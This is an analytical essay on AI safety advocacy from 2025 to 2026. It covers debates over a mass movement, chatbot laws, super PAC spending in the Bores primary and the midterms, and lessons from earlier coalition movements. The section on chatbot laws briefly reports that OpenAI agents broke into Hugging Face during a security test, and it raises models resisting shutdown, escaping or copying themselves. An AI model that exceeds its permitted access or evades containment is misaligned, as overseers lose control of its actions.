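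**Demands that suit a mass movement make poor safety policy.** The best rules change as the technology does. A limit on the computing power used for training, for example, makes less sense once developers can improve results by using more computing power to run a model. Experts can switch demands quickly, but members of a movement can feel betrayed by a switch and split. The modest measures that AI safety groups were pursuing when he wrote, such as transparency and protection for whistleblowers, are too dull to rally anyone.

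Leicht gives a training threshold of 10^25 operations as an example of a demand that was already unworkable in 2025. A year later, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI, and the House version of their bill generally uses that threshold, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. However, their bill would let the head of a new federal department adjust the number every year. The September letter asks Congress to give the government power to set binding standards but doesn't fix them in advance. Its demand can therefore survive a change in the technology, though it would be awkward as a protest slogan.

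Leicht expects the movement's aims to drift because nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths, so they know when to move on from seat belts to speed limits. Without such a measure, Leicht expects members to turn to causes that offer visible results, and politicians to satisfy a vague demand for AI regulation with laws that do little for safety.

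Humans First is the best evidence that the new allies want different policies. It split along party lines, then turned from frontier models to data centres. Its new cause does produce visible results. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres in November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Protesters could damage the credibility of AI safety experts. Research on other movements suggests that radical groups can make moderates look more reasonable, but only if the public can tell them apart. Leicht doubts the public could do so here, because protesters and researchers would probably share funders. Any reckless act by a protester would then count against the researchers. So far the damage looks limited. Senators, mostly Democrats, still came to hear Hinton in September 2026, after months of protests.

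**Opponents will call a donor-organised protest astroturf.** A politician who sees 5,000 protesters infers that many more people agree with them. If AI safety donors assembled the crowd, the politician will discount it, and may also discount people who would have protested anyway. Leicht thinks the campaign against the 2025 moratorium worked because the moratorium's supporters couldn't trace the opposition to organisers with an agenda.

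He was right that the accusation would come, as the attacks on Humans First showed. But opponents also applied the EA label to the open letter by AI company employees, so AI safety groups would not escape such attacks by avoiding protests.

Leicht would prefer a variety of small organisations, each speaking for a particular group on an issue it already cares about, such as artists on copyright or unions on work. His model is Encode, which paired its youth advocacy with legislation on AI-generated images of child abuse. A narrow group is harder for others to take over, and its mistakes don't discredit AI safety researchers. The Institute for Family Studies fits this description. It signed the September letter while advising a conservative group that expected to spend at least eight figures in 2026 on the concerns of parents and workers, according to Fox News.

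### McCoy and Sherman's reply

Alex McCoy and John Sherman think this approach would leave AI safety without enough power to win. McCoy told Transformer that good arguments will never outweigh the industry's money and political influence unless AI safety allies itself with "constituencies who can lend their power together". In his experience, the people a problem hurts most fight hardest against it. He thinks the AI protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres.

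McCoy sees those complaints as part of the same subject. He calls them symptoms, and says the disease is a small group of investors and executives whom nobody can hold to account. His view explains why a union and an AI safety group might both want outside control of the companies. But it doesn't cover everything AI safety advocates fear, because a company that answered to its workers, its customers and the public could still build a system it couldn't control.

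Sherman wants to "make unsafe AI bad for business". He would recruit ordinary people to talk about AI in their own communities, and thinks their main task is to convince others that they can make a difference. Customers can punish a company for a harmful chatbot, but they have less influence over a dangerous model that the company uses only internally, because they may never hear of it.

Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers similarly told Nguyen that her union could put only limited pressure on lawmakers over child safety, but that lawmakers would be nervous if other unions, churches and some allies from the opposite party joined in. Progressive groups have started to threaten candidates openly. In October one of them, Guardrails Action, warned candidates to expect "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations, according to *Progressive groups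 lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026).

Leicht and his critics disagree less than they seem to. The small organisations he recommends are the organised constituencies that McCoy says AI safety lacks. They disagree mainly about whether AI safety groups should create a mass movement themselves. On that question the evidence from 2026 favours Leicht. The movement that Center for AI Safety staff set up drifted within months, whereas several of the organisations that supported the September demands for audits already had their own members, funding and purposes. But Leicht has no answer to the possibility that such organisations will always put their own causes first. He told Transformer that there is a huge gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else, and that he doesn't have a solution.

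### What a chatbot law does about loss of control

SB 243, California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, is a useful test of Sherman's "side roads". It mainly requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is a machine, respond to suicidal thoughts and remind minors to take breaks.

Even if every company had obeyed this law, OpenAI's agents would still have broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were taking part in a security test, so they weren't anyone's companion and no child was using them. None of those duties requires a developer to contain a model during testing, check whether it resists shutdown, or tell the state that it has escaped.

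The law wouldn't do much more if a company released the same model as a companion. The company could comply by adding a notice, a timer and a filter that detects talk of suicide, without changing what the model can do or tends to do.

A stricter law can affect how the models themselves are developed. AB 1064, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have required companies to ensure that chatbots for minors would not encourage self-harm. The signatories of the June letter pointed out that the bill's critics complained they would have to "modify how their underlying models are trained and evaluated". That complaint is a reason for AI safety advocates to take the bill seriously. To guarantee how a model behaves, a developer needs better training and testing methods, and some of those methods might also help keep a more capable model under control.

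The benefit would be uncertain, though. A company could avoid the problem by keeping minors off its chatbots, as Character.AI did with open-ended conversations. A model that never encourages self-harm might still copy itself to another computer when working as an agent. To address loss of control directly, legislators would have to add duties, such as the audits in the September letter, that apply before release and cover models no child will ever use. Many parents would probably accept these duties but could get the protections they want without them.

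### Could a mass movement turn violent?

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk. He had reportedly posted 34 messages over two years in the public chat of PauseAI, a group that campaigns peacefully for a halt to AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack. Some social media users with no apparent link to AI safety applauded it, and the AI publication Transformer warned that widespread anger at AI executives could lead to more violence.

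Transformer argues that political organising makes violence less likely, because it gives angry people something lawful to do. It points out that climate campaigners have spent decades giving the public a frightening message, yet this has not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect. The comparison is reassuring but not conclusive, because climate campaigners rarely say that a few companies might kill everyone within years.

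If the allegations are true, the suspect also had access to a peaceful group and attacked anyway. But a chat server is a weak form of organising. A better test of the argument would be a local group whose members meet in person, have tasks to do and notice when someone starts talking about violence.

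## What did electoral spending on AI safety achieve from 2024 to 2026?

Electoral spending by AI safety advocates helped a few legislators with a record on AI enter or stay in Congress, and it meant the industry's super PACs no longer went unopposed. But the advocates lost the race they spent the most on, and their victories in other races are hard to interpret because the November 2026 election was a Democratic wave. Their largest known donor was Anthropic, a company that opponents already associated with effective altruism (EA).

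### Before the super PACs

In 2024 AI safety groups mostly worked on legislation, such as California's SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored. No AI safety group ran a national election campaign near the scale of 2026. The nearest precedent was in 2022, when a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million on Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who ran for Congress in Oregon on preventing pandemics. Flynn lost the Democratic primary.

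The cryptocurrency industry did much better in 2024. Its super PAC, Fairshake, helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of crypto, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, according to Fortune (2025). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as raising a very large fund, spending it against candidates who want regulation, and rewarding allies in both parties. If it works, other politicians avoid the subject and the industry doesn't have to spend anything on them.

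### The rival networks

In August 2025, AI investors and executives copied the method by launching Leading the Future. One of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, was also a spokesman for Fairshake. A few months later, two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart of Utah and Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Carson also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation.

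The table draws on Citation Needed, a spending tracker run by the writer Molly White, and on Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stronger safeguards, and no federal block on state AI laws | One federal framework that overrides state laws |
| Central super PAC | Public First | Leading the Future |
| Committee for Democratic races | Jobs and Democracy | Think Big |
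| Committee for Republican races | Defending Our Values | American Mission |
| Nonprofit that can keep its donors secret | Public First Action | Build American AI |
| Largest named funders | Anthropic, $40 million to the nonprofit | Marc Andreessen, $25 million; Ben Horowitz, $25 million; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, $25 million |

A network with a committee for each party can praise one candidate as a Trump conservative and another as a progressive without putting both messages under the same name.

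Guardrails Alliance, a third group, launched in June 2026 under the progressive organisers Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix. Tech workers and unions, including the American Federation of Teachers, support it. It had raised about $5 million at its launch and hoped to raise at least $15 million more, according to Blavity. It mainly attacks candidates whom the AI industry supports, to deter other politicians from accepting the industry's help. Unlike Public First, which courts Republicans, it is openly hostile to the Trump administration.

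### How much of the money was Anthropic's?

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says that neither gift can be used to influence the election of any candidate.

Anthropic has supplied no more than about 40% of Public First Action's money. The group had raised over $80 million by 30 June, when Anthropic had given only its first $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's share was then a quarter at most. Its second gift, in July, took the total above $100 million. Scripps News puts Anthropic's share at half, but it seems to compare both gifts with a total announced before the second one.

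Other people therefore paid for the election campaigning, but the public can identify only some of them. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that the central super PAC raised $4.9 million by the end of September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million of it, and five of his employees together gave about $2.2 million. Jobs and Democracy, the committee for Democratic races, raised $20.7 million, including $15.4 million from Public First Action. Since Anthropic's gifts can't pay for such campaigning, most of the committee's money came from donors whose names aren't public.

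The restriction on Anthropic's gifts has a limited effect because Public First Action can use Anthropic's money for polling and advertisements about AI policy, which frees other donors' money for candidates.

Leading the Future is more open about its donors, as Transformer pointed out. Its super PACs name all their donors, though its nonprofit, Build American AI, does not. The fundraising totals it announces are less reliable. In April 2026 it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but Citation Needed found only $75.8 million in its three super PACs' filings that summer. The larger figure probably includes pledges and money held by the nonprofit.

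### The Alex Bores primary

The two networks spent more on Alex Bores than on any other candidate. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. In 2026 he ran for Congress in the 12th district, a part of Manhattan so Democratic that the June primary effectively chose its next representative.

Leading the Future, a pro-AI super PAC, released its first candidate advertisements in December 2025, about Bores and Chris Gober, a Texas Republican. Gold describes them in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. The advertisement against Bores criticised him for wanting states to regulate AI, while the one supporting Gober didn't mention AI directly. Bores replied that a "handful of AI billionaires" were angry because he would stand up to them to protect jobs, children's minds and security. He later shared an advertisement about Adam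 Raine, the Californian teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI. So although Bores had written a law on catastrophic risk, he also campaigned on harms that voters already knew about.

By 19 February, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First had responded with $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). A filing in FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) shows that Public First had spent about $3.9 million by 9 June. The final figure in Transformer's tracker is $15.03 million, so about $11 million came in the last two weeks, when many voters had probably already decided.

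Smaller groups helped too. Guardrails Alliance spent $250,000. Transformer reports that Dream NYC, a super PAC funded by employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street, had such close ties to the Bores campaign that a watchdog warned of possible illegal coordination.

Leading the Future spent just over $8.1 million in total against Bores. He came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The industry's donors had therefore defeated Bores, who wrote an AI law, but had not replaced him with an opponent of AI regulation.

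The result does not show that their money beat Bores. Public First alone spent almost twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him, and voters had other reasons to choose between two Democrats. It is also impossible to tell how Bores would have done without Public First's $15 million. A state legislator considering a similar bill could see the race as a warning or as a promise of help.

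### The donors who pulled back

The attack on Bores cost Leading the Future financial support. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, which its organisers credited to a backlash against the industry's spending. Greg Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million, about three times what the group had spent against Bores, but withdrew the offer after OpenAI's employees protested. In mid-October Ron Conway, an investor and the group's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't donate again, according to NDTV Profit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

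The primary was probably not the only reason the super PACs retreated. Between June and October, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and opposition to data centres grew. Sledge reports that campaign-finance and industry observers think the super PACs retreated because they realised how unpopular AI had become.

### Did opponents use effective altruism against Bores?

Opponents had material for such an attack. Transformer reported that Public First's named donors included people linked to EA and to the Bay Area's AI safety community. However, the main accounts of the race contain no sign that Leading the Future used EA against Bores. Gold mentions only his support for state regulation. Scripps News and NDTV Profit do not mention EA, and neither do Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, who interviewed Bores after the November election in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

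Someone may well have used the label in a leaflet or social media post that national news stories didn't record. But Think Big had good reasons to avoid it. Few voters knew what effective altruism was, and a committee funded by AI investors would have drawn attention to its own donors by complaining about the candidate's. The race is therefore weak evidence on whether EA stigma loses a candidate votes.

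### The November results

Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. NDTV Profit published these counts in the days after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were undecided, so its final record may differ slightly.

The two sums add up to at least $117 million, but trackers based on federal filings show much less. Stan puts spending by all AI super PACs at $79 million, across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage, using Transformer's tracker, gives a total of $72.3 million as of 6 November. Of that, $44.4 million came from groups that favour regulation, including Guardrails Alliance. So at least $18 million of what Public First says it spent must have gone on things the tracker doesn't count.

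The trackers count independent expenditures, which is spending on messages that urge people to vote for or against a federal candidate. They leave out salaries, advertisements that discuss AI without asking for a vote, and spending on state campaigns, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. The filings are therefore a better measure of spending on congressional candidates, but NDTV Profit's larger figures are closer to the groups' total political spending.

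By Gage's count, Leading the Future's candidates lost all three competitive general elections it entered: Darline Graham in the South Carolina Senate race, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Graham was its biggest bet. Estimates of its network's spending on her range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million, partly because some of the money came from a newer committee, Building the Future. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points.

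### Why win rates are misleading

A super PAC can raise its win rate by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. Fairshake claimed 86 wins in 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that all 74 of Fairshake's clear or likely favourites won, but only 10 of its 18 candidates in competitive races did. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

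Leading the Future's rate of 85% has the same weakness, because most of its candidates were in safe seats. Public First's rate was lower, at 59%, but the group took more risks. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that the AI networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections, so neither side's record is strong evidence of its power to swing one.

The national swing toward Democrats makes the figures even harder to interpret. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so a group that mostly opposed Republicans would have looked successful whatever it did. Gage credits Guardrails Alliance and an allied super PAC, Tomorrow Together, with defeating 11 out of 11 targets. But both groups targeted Jon Husted, the Ohio senator who lost to Sherrod Brown, so there were only ten targets, nine of them Republicans. Gage also warns that the effects of the spending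 and the national swing are hard to separate.

The tenth target's defeat is more informative because a swing against Republicans can't explain it. Guardrails Alliance campaigned against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, and spent $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him (UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). This doesn't prove that the money decided the race, since Gomez may have been vulnerable for other reasons.

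Valerie Foushee of North Carolina may owe more to Public First than any other winner does. Public First spent $1.62 million to help her in a March primary against Nida Allam, a progressive, which she won only narrowly, according to NDTV Profit. Foushee already co-chaired the House Democrats' commission on AI, so the money helped keep a sympathetic member in Congress.

### What the winners may do

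Influence depends on what legislators do once elected. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, is the most important gain for AI safety because few new members of Congress have drafted a law on frontier AI. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him. But he ran in San Francisco, which would have elected a Democrat in any year.

Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI Act, won a competitive seat. Jobs and Democracy spent about $600,000 against his Republican opponent, Gabe Evans. Rutinel knows how to get an AI law through a legislature, but the Colorado law was mainly about discrimination by algorithms.

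Leading the Future can't count on every candidate it helped to agree with it. Donalds came out in favour of state AI rules. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails" and says AI "could also destroy our kids". Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in support, is closer to its position and stresses American innovation and competitiveness.

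However, Leading the Future needs less from its allies than Public First does. A law must pass both chambers and avoid a veto, so a few well-placed members can stop or weaken it. A member who never speaks against AI regulation in public can still keep a bill off a committee's agenda.

### A bipartisan effort with partisan results

Public First tried seriously to support both parties. By July, according to Citation Needed, 75% of its spending had supported Democrats and 23% had supported Republicans, but most of the Democratic share went to Bores. Excluding that money, Jobs and Democracy spent about $3.5 million on the whole election, less than the $4.7 million the network had already spent for Republicans by July. Including the $3 million for Wiener's supporters would bring spending on the two parties closer to equal, or put the Democrats somewhat ahead.

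The results differed sharply by party. Gage lists four Democratic winners in November (Wiener, Rutinel, Brian Poindexter in Ohio and Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania) and only one Republican, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. Four of Public First's Republicans lost: Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida. Singer lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom the industry-funded Leading the Future had helped in his primary.

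The wave explains this pattern better than anything Public First did, since Republicans supported by Leading the Future also lost their close races. To find out whether AI safety money helped or hurt, researchers would have to compare the Republicans Public First supported with similar candidates in similar districts who received none of it.

Some critics think Public First supported the wrong candidates. A commenter on Transformer's article about the group's donors argues that it backed MAGA conservatives with no real commitment to AI safety and alienated the left by entering contested Democratic primaries. In one such primary, Public First helped Foushee defeat a progressive whose allies might also have supported AI regulation.

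AI safety advocates will still need Republican votes in the Senate. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes" there. If Democrats won all nine Senate seats that changed hands, they will have 56 votes and need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Public First therefore had good reason to court Republicans. Its four losing Republicans were all running for the House, so their defeats don't affect the Senate count, and Ricketts will have a vote in the Senate.

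### What the exit polls asked

In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called data centres a crucial or major factor, but the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* describes them as rating AI and data centres together. If the question covered both, voters worried about electricity bills and voters worried about extinction could have given the same answer. Voters who wanted a data centre for the jobs could also have called the issue crucial.

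The poll also found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. That is a clearer judgement on the technology, but it doesn't show what kind of harm voters had in mind or that AI determined anyone's vote. To find out whether AI safety won votes, a pollster would have to ask voters about a particular policy, such as testing models before release, and whether the candidates' positions on it had changed their choice.

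Politicians may not wait for better evidence. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to fear going against voters more than they fear the industry's money. If he is right, the data-centre backlash has weakened Leading the Future's threat at no cost to Public First. But members could satisfy those voters by restricting data centres without regulating frontier models.

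### Does Anthropic's money reduce the stigma?

Anthropic's gifts make AI safety politics less dependent on Dustin Moskovitz and other long-standing EA donors. The named donors to Public First's super PACs also include employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. But these employees work in the same industry as Anthropic, and Transformer's description suggests that several belong to the community that AI safety advocates were trying to reach beyond.

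Anthropic is a poor substitute for Moskovitz, who has invested in the company, when the audience dislikes EA. Pete Hegseth had already tied Anthropic to EA in an attack in February 2026, despite Dario Amodei's efforts to distance himself from the movement.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the rules. Citation Needed says critics suspect it of promoting policies that would benefit its business, a version of David Sacks's warning about regulatory capture. In Anthropic's defence, it wants the government to be able to slow or block the release of dangerous models, including its own. A company that only wanted an advantage over small competitors would not need to ask for that. But voters and legislators can't easily tell a sincere request for regulation from a self-interested one, and anonymous donors make it harder.

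Guardrails Alliance is further from EA because much of its support comes from unions with their own members and money. But Republicans have little reason to trust a group founded partly to resist Trump. Public First is better placed to approach them, although a connection to Anthropic is more awkward for them than for other politicians. The Republicans Public First supported in 2026 haven't shown that they can accept that connection, because a super PAC doesn't need a candidate's permission to spend money on their behalf.

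## What happened when other movements broadened beyond a stigmatized base?

Movements with an unpopular base have won laws by finding advocates whom opponents could not easily dismiss, though the laws often gave the founders only part of what they wanted. In the United States, campaigns for AIDS funding, medical cannabis and prison reform all succeeded this way. But the nuclear freeze campaign lost despite support from churches, physicians and most of the public, and an attempt to recruit evangelical Christians to the climate movement may even have made matters worse.

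### Ryan White and AIDS funding

In the 1980s many Americans blamed AIDS on gay men and people who injected drugs. Ryan White, an Indiana teenager with haemophilia, belonged to neither group and had caught HIV from contaminated blood products. In 1985 officials barred him from his school, and the dispute made him famous. The historian Renfro writes in *Ryan White's Story Exposed—and Obscured—the Truth About AIDS* (2023) that White instantly won the sympathy that other people with AIDS had been asking for since the early 1980s.

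White died in April 1990. That August President George H. W. Bush signed the Ryan White CARE Act, which created a federal care programme for people with HIV. By 2020 it served more than 530,000 people, according to The AIDS Institute's *30 Years of the Ryan White CARE Act* (2020).

The bill was popular before it was named after White. In *I Am the Face of AIDS*, Bunk's extract from his book about White, Renfro counts 25 cosponsors in early March and six more in early April. By May there were 66, enough to stop Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican hostile to gay people, from blocking the bill with a filibuster. White's death and the renaming came so close together that it is hard to say which persuaded the later cosponsors. White made the bill safer to vote for, but Renfro also credits an increasingly militant AIDS movement, whose protests had already pushed the government to do more.

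Gay men and drug users could use the new services too, so the activists got money for the people they represented, but the stigma remained. Praise for White's innocence implied that other patients were guilty, and after he died a woman wrote to the Indianapolis Star asking homosexuals and drug users to accept responsibility for his death. Helms claimed to be protecting victims like White from everyone else with the disease. The activists replied, on flyers from 1988, that all people with AIDS were innocent. White's fame also gave a misleading picture of which children were ill, since 52% of American children living with AIDS in 1990 were Black.

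Bereaved parents could have a similar effect on AI policy. The CARE Act was named after Ryan White, a sympathetic boy with AIDS, and it funded HIV treatment for adults as well as children. The GUARD Act's ban on companion chatbots, however, would protect only minors.

### Medical cannabis

Patients helped campaigners for legal cannabis overcome the drug's association with hippies. Robert Randall, who had glaucoma, won access to government-grown cannabis in the 1970s. The federal government then supplied a few other patients, but the programme peaked at 30 people, according to Contexts' *It's High Time*, and accepted no new patients after 1992. Federal drug officials also ignored their own administrative judge, who had found cannabis remarkably safe. Campaigners turned to state ballots and won their first medical law in California in 1996.

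Parents of children with severe epilepsy came later and asked only for cannabidiol (CBD), a cannabis extract that doesn't make people high. In August 2013 a CNN documentary featured five-year-old Charlotte Figi, whose seizures had fallen from hundreds a week to almost none. Deseret News' *These parents fought to legalize CBD in Utah a decade ago* describes a group of Utah parents who saw CBD oil as a medical issue, not a political one. Utah, one of the most conservative states, legalised it in 2014.

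That year Congress also barred the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical markets, and in 2018 it legalised CBD and other hemp products, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Dodgy science, poor access and high prices*. The parents were only partly responsible, because 23 states had medical cannabis laws by the middle of the decade, and most of those laws passed before Charlotte Figi became widely known.

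The movement's founders kept their larger aim. Twenty-four states had legalised recreational use by 2024, so opponents who had called medical cannabis a first step were largely right. Narrow laws were not always final. Utah's voters approved a wider medical programme four years after the CBD law, but until then a cancer patient who wanted the whole plant could still face arrest.

This is the best precedent for John Sherman's "side roads" to AI safety. However, every step concerned the same plant, so each made the next look less frightening. A law on children's chatbots does much less to prepare the way for testing frontier models.

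### Conservatives and prison reform

For decades Republicans won elections by calling Democrats soft on crime, and by the 1980s many Democrats supported harsh sentences too. Liberals who wanted fewer people in prison needed conservatives to call for that first.

Charles Colson was well placed to challenge conservatives on prisons. An aide to President Nixon, he became a born-again Christian as the Watergate scandal unfolded, then served seven months in prison. In 1976 he founded Prison Fellowship, an evangelical ministry to inmates. Dagan and Teles (2015), in *How Conservatives Turned Against Mass Incarceration*, explain that his strict views on abortion and gay rights gave him credibility with conservatives. His colleague Pat Nolan, once the Republican leader in the California Assembly, had served 25 months in prison. Over many years the two won over prominent conservatives, including the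 anti-tax campaigner Grover Norquist and Newt Gingrich, the former Speaker of the House.

In *Prison Break*, Dagan and Teles call this process identity vouching. According to Reason's review, people will consider an unorthodox idea if a leader or organisation they trust supports it. Colson and Nolan also argued from conservative principles, such as redemption and distrust of big government, rather than repeating the liberal case about racism.

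Texas gave the reformers an example to copy. In 2007, analysts expected the state to have 14,000 more prisoners within five years. Jerry Madden, a Republican, and John Whitmire, a Democrat, persuaded the legislature to put about $240 million into addiction treatment and other ways to keep people from returning to prison. In 2010, a Texas think tank launched Right on Crime, a campaign that presented such reforms as the conservative position. Nolan's friends were among its signatories.

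Much of the money and expertise came from outside the conservative movement. The centrist Pew Charitable Trusts funded Nolan's advocacy and many of Madden's speaking trips. The liberal Public Welfare Foundation also supported Nolan's group. The funders didn't hide or advertise these grants, and they mostly let the conservatives choose their own arguments.

Open Philanthropy, later the largest funder of AI safety, did much the same. In May 2016 it gave $200,000 for Nolan's work, partly to "help build new political constituencies" for reform, according to Open Philanthropy's *American Conservative Union Foundation — Center for Criminal Justice Reform (2016)* (2016). Five grants to his centre between 2016 and 2021 totalled $993,000. Open Philanthropy worried that Nolan might spend his time on changes that conservatives liked but that would barely reduce the number of prisoners. Few people in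 Washington had heard of effective altruism (EA) then, so the grants don't show how conservatives would react to a similar grant now.

The liberals who started the work lost control of its aims. The Open Society Institute, George Soros's foundation, had proposed moving money from prisons to schools, clinics and parks in the neighbourhoods with the most residents in prison. Reforms carried out under the name "justice reinvestment" instead put most of the money into probation, halfway houses and other parts of the justice system. Leaders of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Sentencing Project complained about this and about how little the reforms cut incarceration. Dagan and Teles agree that the approach was limited but call it a substantial improvement.

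Some founders were happy to give up the credit. Reason reports that the progressive campaigner Van Jones drew applause at a conservative conference when he told the audience, as praise, "You are stealing my issue!"

Conservative support was also less secure than it had looked. The day before the 2016 election, Teles warned in Cato Unbound's *Why Criminal Justice Reform Still Needs the Right* (2016) that rising murder rates and Donald Trump's law-and-order campaign were already weakening it. The political scientist Marie Gottschalk replied that she doubted Republicans had ever been serious about reform, because conservatives mainly wanted to save money, while former prisoners need education and health care. But in December 2018 Trump signed the First Step Act, which shortened some federal sentences, so the coalition survived the change of leader better than Teles had feared.

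### The nuclear freeze

Opponents had long accused peace campaigners of wanting to disarm only their own side. In 1980 the defence researcher Randall Forsberg answered them by proposing that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Older disarmament groups such as SANE took up the proposal, and TIME reported that new organisations of physicians, lawyers and business people had joined them.

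In 1982, ten states and 37 cities and counties, covering about 30% of American voters, voted on a nuclear freeze, according to Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*. The historian Lawrence Wittner writes in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that every major religious body except the fundamentalist denominations supported the freeze. In five polls from 1983, an average of 72% of Americans favoured it and 20% opposed it. Support was almost the same as the year before, even though the Reagan administration had tried to discredit the movement.

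The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a freeze. The campaign's new partners had their own members and their own reasons for supporting it, and its demand could be stated in one sentence, but only President Reagan could negotiate with Moscow, and he opposed a freeze. The House endorsed a version of the freeze in a nonbinding resolution in May 1983, then voted money for the new MX missile later that month. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan won 49 states.

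The campaigners may also have had indirect effects. In December 1982 Congress held up money for the MX missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, call this the first time a modern president had lost a vote on an important weapons programme. In 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy their medium-range missiles. Wittner gives the movement some of the credit for ending the arms race, but Peterson (2011), in *Peace through strength*, objects that former members' memoirs dominate the movement's history. The sociologist David Meyer claims more cautiously that decades of anti-nuclear campaigns helped put "some brakes" on the arms race.

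Of all these campaigns, the freeze was most like the campaign against superintelligence, because both warn of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet and ask a government to stop while a rival might continue. That similarity makes it less encouraging that 69% of likely voters in a 2026 poll supported prohibiting superintelligence for now.

### Evangelicals and climate change

Environmental groups hoped to pass a law limiting carbon emissions after the 2008 election and knew they would need Republican votes. Most conservatives considered environmentalism a liberal cause, and some evangelicals associated it with paganism. The Hewlett and Energy Foundations therefore paid the Evangelical Environmental Network to recruit church leaders, according to *Spreading the Gospel of Climate Change* (Bean and Teles 2015). In February 2006 the network launched the Evangelical Climate Initiative, signed by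 the best-selling author Rick Warren and other well-known pastors. The scholar McCammack thought evangelicals were perhaps "America's greatest hope" for climate legislation.

In January, before the launch, a group led by the theologian Calvin Beisner, with help from an organisation that opposed environmental regulation, urged the National Association of Evangelicals to take no position. The association's chief lobbyist, Richard Cizik, withdrew his signature. He kept speaking about climate change, and James Dobson attacked him on a radio programme that millions of evangelicals heard. None of the megachurch pastors who had signed would criticise Dobson publicly. After Democrats won Congress that November, Beisner said some evangelicals "fell prey to a strategy to split their vote", Religion News Service (2006) reported. Cizik lost his job in December 2008, though the immediate cause was his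 openness to same-sex civil unions.

Bean and Teles attribute the collapse to the initiative's lack of mobilized power, meaning a base of supporters who want a policy strongly enough to fight for it. It had only convening power, the ability to bring leaders together and get their signatures. Many signatories did little beyond signing, and the head of one church's environmental ministry avoided mentioning climate change even though the senior pastor had signed. The network's director, Jim Ball, had wanted to spend three to five years organising congregations, but few foundations would pay for anything that wasn't tied to a bill.

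The initiative also threatened an important part of the Republican coalition. Barrett Duke, who ran policy for the Southern Baptists' public-policy arm, told Bean and Teles that Cizik worried economic conservatives more than religious ones. Even Colson was on the other side, having signed a declaration in 2000 that free markets were the best way to look after the earth. Evangelicals could follow him on prisons without upsetting any major Republican ally, but a limit on carbon emissions would have cost the coal and oil industries a great deal.

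The House passed a climate bill in 2009 with eight Republican votes, but it died in the Senate the next year. Between 2007 and 2010, the share of conservatives who believed global warming had begun fell from about half to 30%. Bean and Teles attribute that fall largely to a wider effort to unite Republicans against President Obama, so the evangelical campaign can't have caused most of it. But the backlash made opposing climate action part of what it meant to be a conservative evangelical. Egan and Mullin (2023) point out in *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change* that thirty years ago the two parties responded to the issue in much the same way.

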